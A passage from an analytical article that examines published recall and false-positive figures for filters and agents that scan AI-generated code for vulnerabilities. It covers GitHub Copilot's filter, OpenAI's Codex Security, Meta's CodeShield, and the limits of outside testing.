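Together, the three named patterns fell from 38% to 21%, while the other nine kinds fell only from 36% to 30%. A working filter would produce this kind of difference. But the largest improvement was in poorly protected credentials, which GitHub hadn't named, and unsafe loading became twice as common. Because kinds that the filter may not have targeted also changed this much, the drop in the named three is weak evidence that the filter caused it.

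Several other things changed between the two studies. GitHub upgraded the model that writes the suggestions and announced the upgrade alongside the filter. Majdinasab and colleagues judged most of the code with a newer version of CodeQL, which no longer worked with the original study's special queries for some path injections and hard-coded credentials. They therefore used different queries for two of the three named patterns, and they consider the new version one reason for the result on hard-coded credentials.

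The newer study also removed duplicate suggestions more strictly and excluded code with syntax errors, which changed how much each prompt counted toward the total. For example, one prompt about missing authentication supplied 10 of the original suggestions and 32 of the new ones. If every prompt counts equally, the vulnerable share falls from about 40% to 21%, a much larger improvement than the published one.

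GitHub designed the filter to imitate scanners like CodeQL, and the study's oracle also depends on a scanner. Even in a perfectly matched comparison, code with a flaw that scanners usually miss could therefore pass the filter and then count as secure. To measure the filter's own effect, a tester would need the same version of Copilot with the filter on and off, and an oracle that doesn't depend on a scanner.

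### OpenAI's figures for its security agent

OpenAI has published more numbers than most companies. In October 2025 it introduced Aardvark, an agent it renamed Codex Security in March 2026. Its main claims come from the announcements *Introducing Aardvark*, *Codex Security now in research preview* and *Daybreak* (2026).

| Date | Published figure | Tested on | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Found 92% of vulnerabilities | "Golden" repositories with known and planted flaws | Number of flaws, who labeled them, false alarms |
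| March 2026 | False positive rates down by more than 50% | Repositories in the trial program | The rates before and after, who judged the findings |
| March 2026 | 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings | 1.2 million commits in 30 days | How many findings were correct, how many flaws it missed |
| June 2026 | More than 70,000 findings that people marked as fixed | 30 million commits in 30,000 code bases | Total number of findings, how many flaws it missed |

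OpenAI's 92% is the only recall figure among these results, and it combines known vulnerabilities with planted ones. The announcement doesn't report them separately, and in NIST's Wireshark test the tools found planted bugs about three times as often as existing ones. If 70 of 100 flaws were planted and the agent found all of them, it would need only 22 of the 30 known ones (73%) to reach 92%. The known flaws may also have been public before OpenAI trained the model.

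An independent test of a related product, the Codex Security plugin, had a result much lower than 92%. In this test, by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 sol found 56% of the vulnerabilities without the plugin and about 8 percentage points fewer with it. The plugin is not the same as the cloud product, the model was different, and the test required a correct explanation of the cause. The lower result does not prove that the 92% was wrong, but it is a good reason not to expect 92% on another team's code.

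The missing false alarm rate matters because, by OpenAI's count, only about 1.2% of commits introduce bugs. On the generous assumption that all of these bugs are vulnerabilities, 10,000 commits would include 120 vulnerable ones, and an agent with 92% recall would catch 110 of them. If it also flagged 1% of the sound commits, 53% of its flags would be correct, and if it flagged 10% of the sound commits, only 10% would be correct.

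The 2026 figures describe changes and totals. A fall of more than 50% in false positives could mean that wrong findings went from 80% of all findings to under 40%, or from 10% to under 5%, and the agent would be very different to use in each case. OpenAI also cites the fact that critical findings appeared in fewer than 0.1% of commits as evidence that the agent finds serious problems with little noise, but an agent that missed most serious problems would also report few of them.

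Findings that people marked as fixed are better evidence than raw alerts because somebody acted on them. But without the total number of findings, we can't calculate what share were useful. OpenAI gives a second total of more than 500,000 findings that its system automatically classified as fixed, but doesn't explain how the classification works. Code can change for unrelated reasons, so a false alarm could disappear and count as fixed. The clearest confirmation comes from outside projects, which accepted some of the reports. By March 2026, the agent's findings had led to 14 CVE records.

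The June announcement also includes benchmark scores for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for approved security specialists. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, where an agent has to reproduce known vulnerabilities, and 39.5% on ExploitGym, where it has to turn them into working attacks. Neither task requires finding an unknown flaw in new code. The model scored 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro, which does test discovery and so is closer to a filter's job. OpenAI cautions that benchmarks are only partial evidence and says it is still evaluating the model on complex repositories.

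According to Anthropic's *Claude Code Security*, Claude re-examines each of its findings and tries to disprove it before an analyst sees it. This could remove many false alarms, but a buyer would need error counts from before and after this step to know how well it works.

### Obstacles to outside testing

Majdinasab and colleagues had practical problems that would affect anyone testing a commercial assistant. They couldn't reproduce the original study's results because they couldn't determine which version of Copilot it had used. The setting for the number of suggestions didn't work, and Copilot returned a random number of them each time. Copilot also no longer displayed a confidence score for each suggestion, and it often produced code that CodeQL couldn't analyze.

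Independent results can also be hard to match to a product. NIST hides the names of the tools in its trials, and Lipp and colleagues didn't name the commercial scanner that did best in their study. A buyer can learn from these studies how well scanners tend to perform, but not how well a particular one does.

Outsiders who notice a vulnerability that a filter missed also have little financial reason to document it. GitHub pays researchers for reporting security problems in its products, but not for reporting insecure code suggested by Copilot or proposed by its coding agent. This exclusion is sensible because anyone could generate bad suggestions by the thousand. GitHub invites people to report vulnerable patterns by email, but these reports go to the company and don't produce a public count.

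### When the model changes and the figure doesn't

A filter's recall can change when the model changes, even if the filter stays the same. Suppose a model's code contains 100 flaws and a filter catches 79 of them. A newer model avoids 60 of those 79, perhaps by always using parameterized queries, but still makes the 21 mistakes that the filter misses. The filter now catches 19 of 40 flaws, so its recall has dropped from 79% to 48%, even though the code has 60 fewer flaws.

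This example is invented, but the mix of flaws can shift quickly, as it did in Copilot's suggestions. Hard-coded credentials disappeared from the replication's results, while unsafe loading of data doubled. CodeShield's validation dates from the same year, when Meta was testing Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. CodeShield's recall on code from late-2026 models could be higher or lower.

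The products also change. Aardvark ran on GPT-5 when OpenAI reported the 92%. By March 2026, OpenAI had more than halved the false positive rate, and it released another update to the Codex Security plugin in June. Recall may now be higher than 92%, or the changes that reduced false positives may have lowered it. OpenAI would have to repeat the test to find out.

Public test material can also make a figure less reliable over time. Bhatt and colleagues warn that models may have trained on the open-source code behind some of CyberSecEval's prompts. A model that memorized this code might reproduce the flagged lines exactly, and the detector would catch those more easily than a flaw the model wrote in its own way.

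### The makers' case

The companies can fairly reply that they never presented these filters as complete protection. Wan and colleagues write that CodeShield is "not a panacea" and recommend further static and dynamic analysis before the code is used. They also describe their benchmark as a test for obviously insecure practices, not for subtle bugs that depend on a program's logic. GitHub called its 2023 filter a first step and sold separate scanning tools for later stages. The AI findings it added to pull requests in July 2026 are informational and are labeled to distinguish them from CodeQL's results, according to GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026).

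A filter with modest recall can be worthwhile as one of several checks. If it catches half the vulnerabilities and a later review catches half of the rest, only a quarter remain. In practice, the later check is likely to miss some of the same flaws, as CodeQL and Semgrep did on GPT-4o's programs. Users may also check less carefully if they believe a filter has already caught the vulnerabilities. Codeium similarly argued that GitHub's announcement could discourage companies from investing in dedicated security tools.

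A filter's makers can also object to tests that go beyond what they claimed. GitHub named three patterns, so a missing authorization check that gets through doesn't contradict its announcement. Such tests still matter to the filter's users, who need to know what else to check for.

Independent tests can also understate how well a tool works. NIST noted that its trials didn't reproduce how developers write their own rules and suppress false alarms. Codex Security gives users even more to adjust. They can edit its description of what a project does and which inputs it trusts. The agent can use their feedback in later scans and test suspected flaws in a running copy of the system if the team sets one up. A researcher who runs it once with default settings would miss any benefit from these options.

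### Recall in everyday use

Meta, GitHub and OpenAI have not published recall figures measured in everyday use. Meta measured its figure on prompts that its own detector had selected, OpenAI used repositories it had prepared, and GitHub published no figure for its 2023 filter. Nobody has therefore shown directly that a filter catches a smaller share of vulnerabilities in use than its maker reported. The evidence for expecting a drop is indirect. Independent tests of similar tools often produce much lower figures, and the published tests differ from everyday use in ways that tend to raise the score.

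Measuring recall in the field would take a lot of labor, even for the makers, who have the traffic. In the earlier example, where 1% of outputs are insecure and CodeShield performs as it did in Meta's test, it would pass about 9,710 of every 10,000 outputs, including 21 insecure ones. Reviewers sampling at random would have to label about 23,000 passed outputs to find 50 insecure ones. At ten minutes each, the time Tencent's developers needed for an alarm, that would take more than 3,800 hours.
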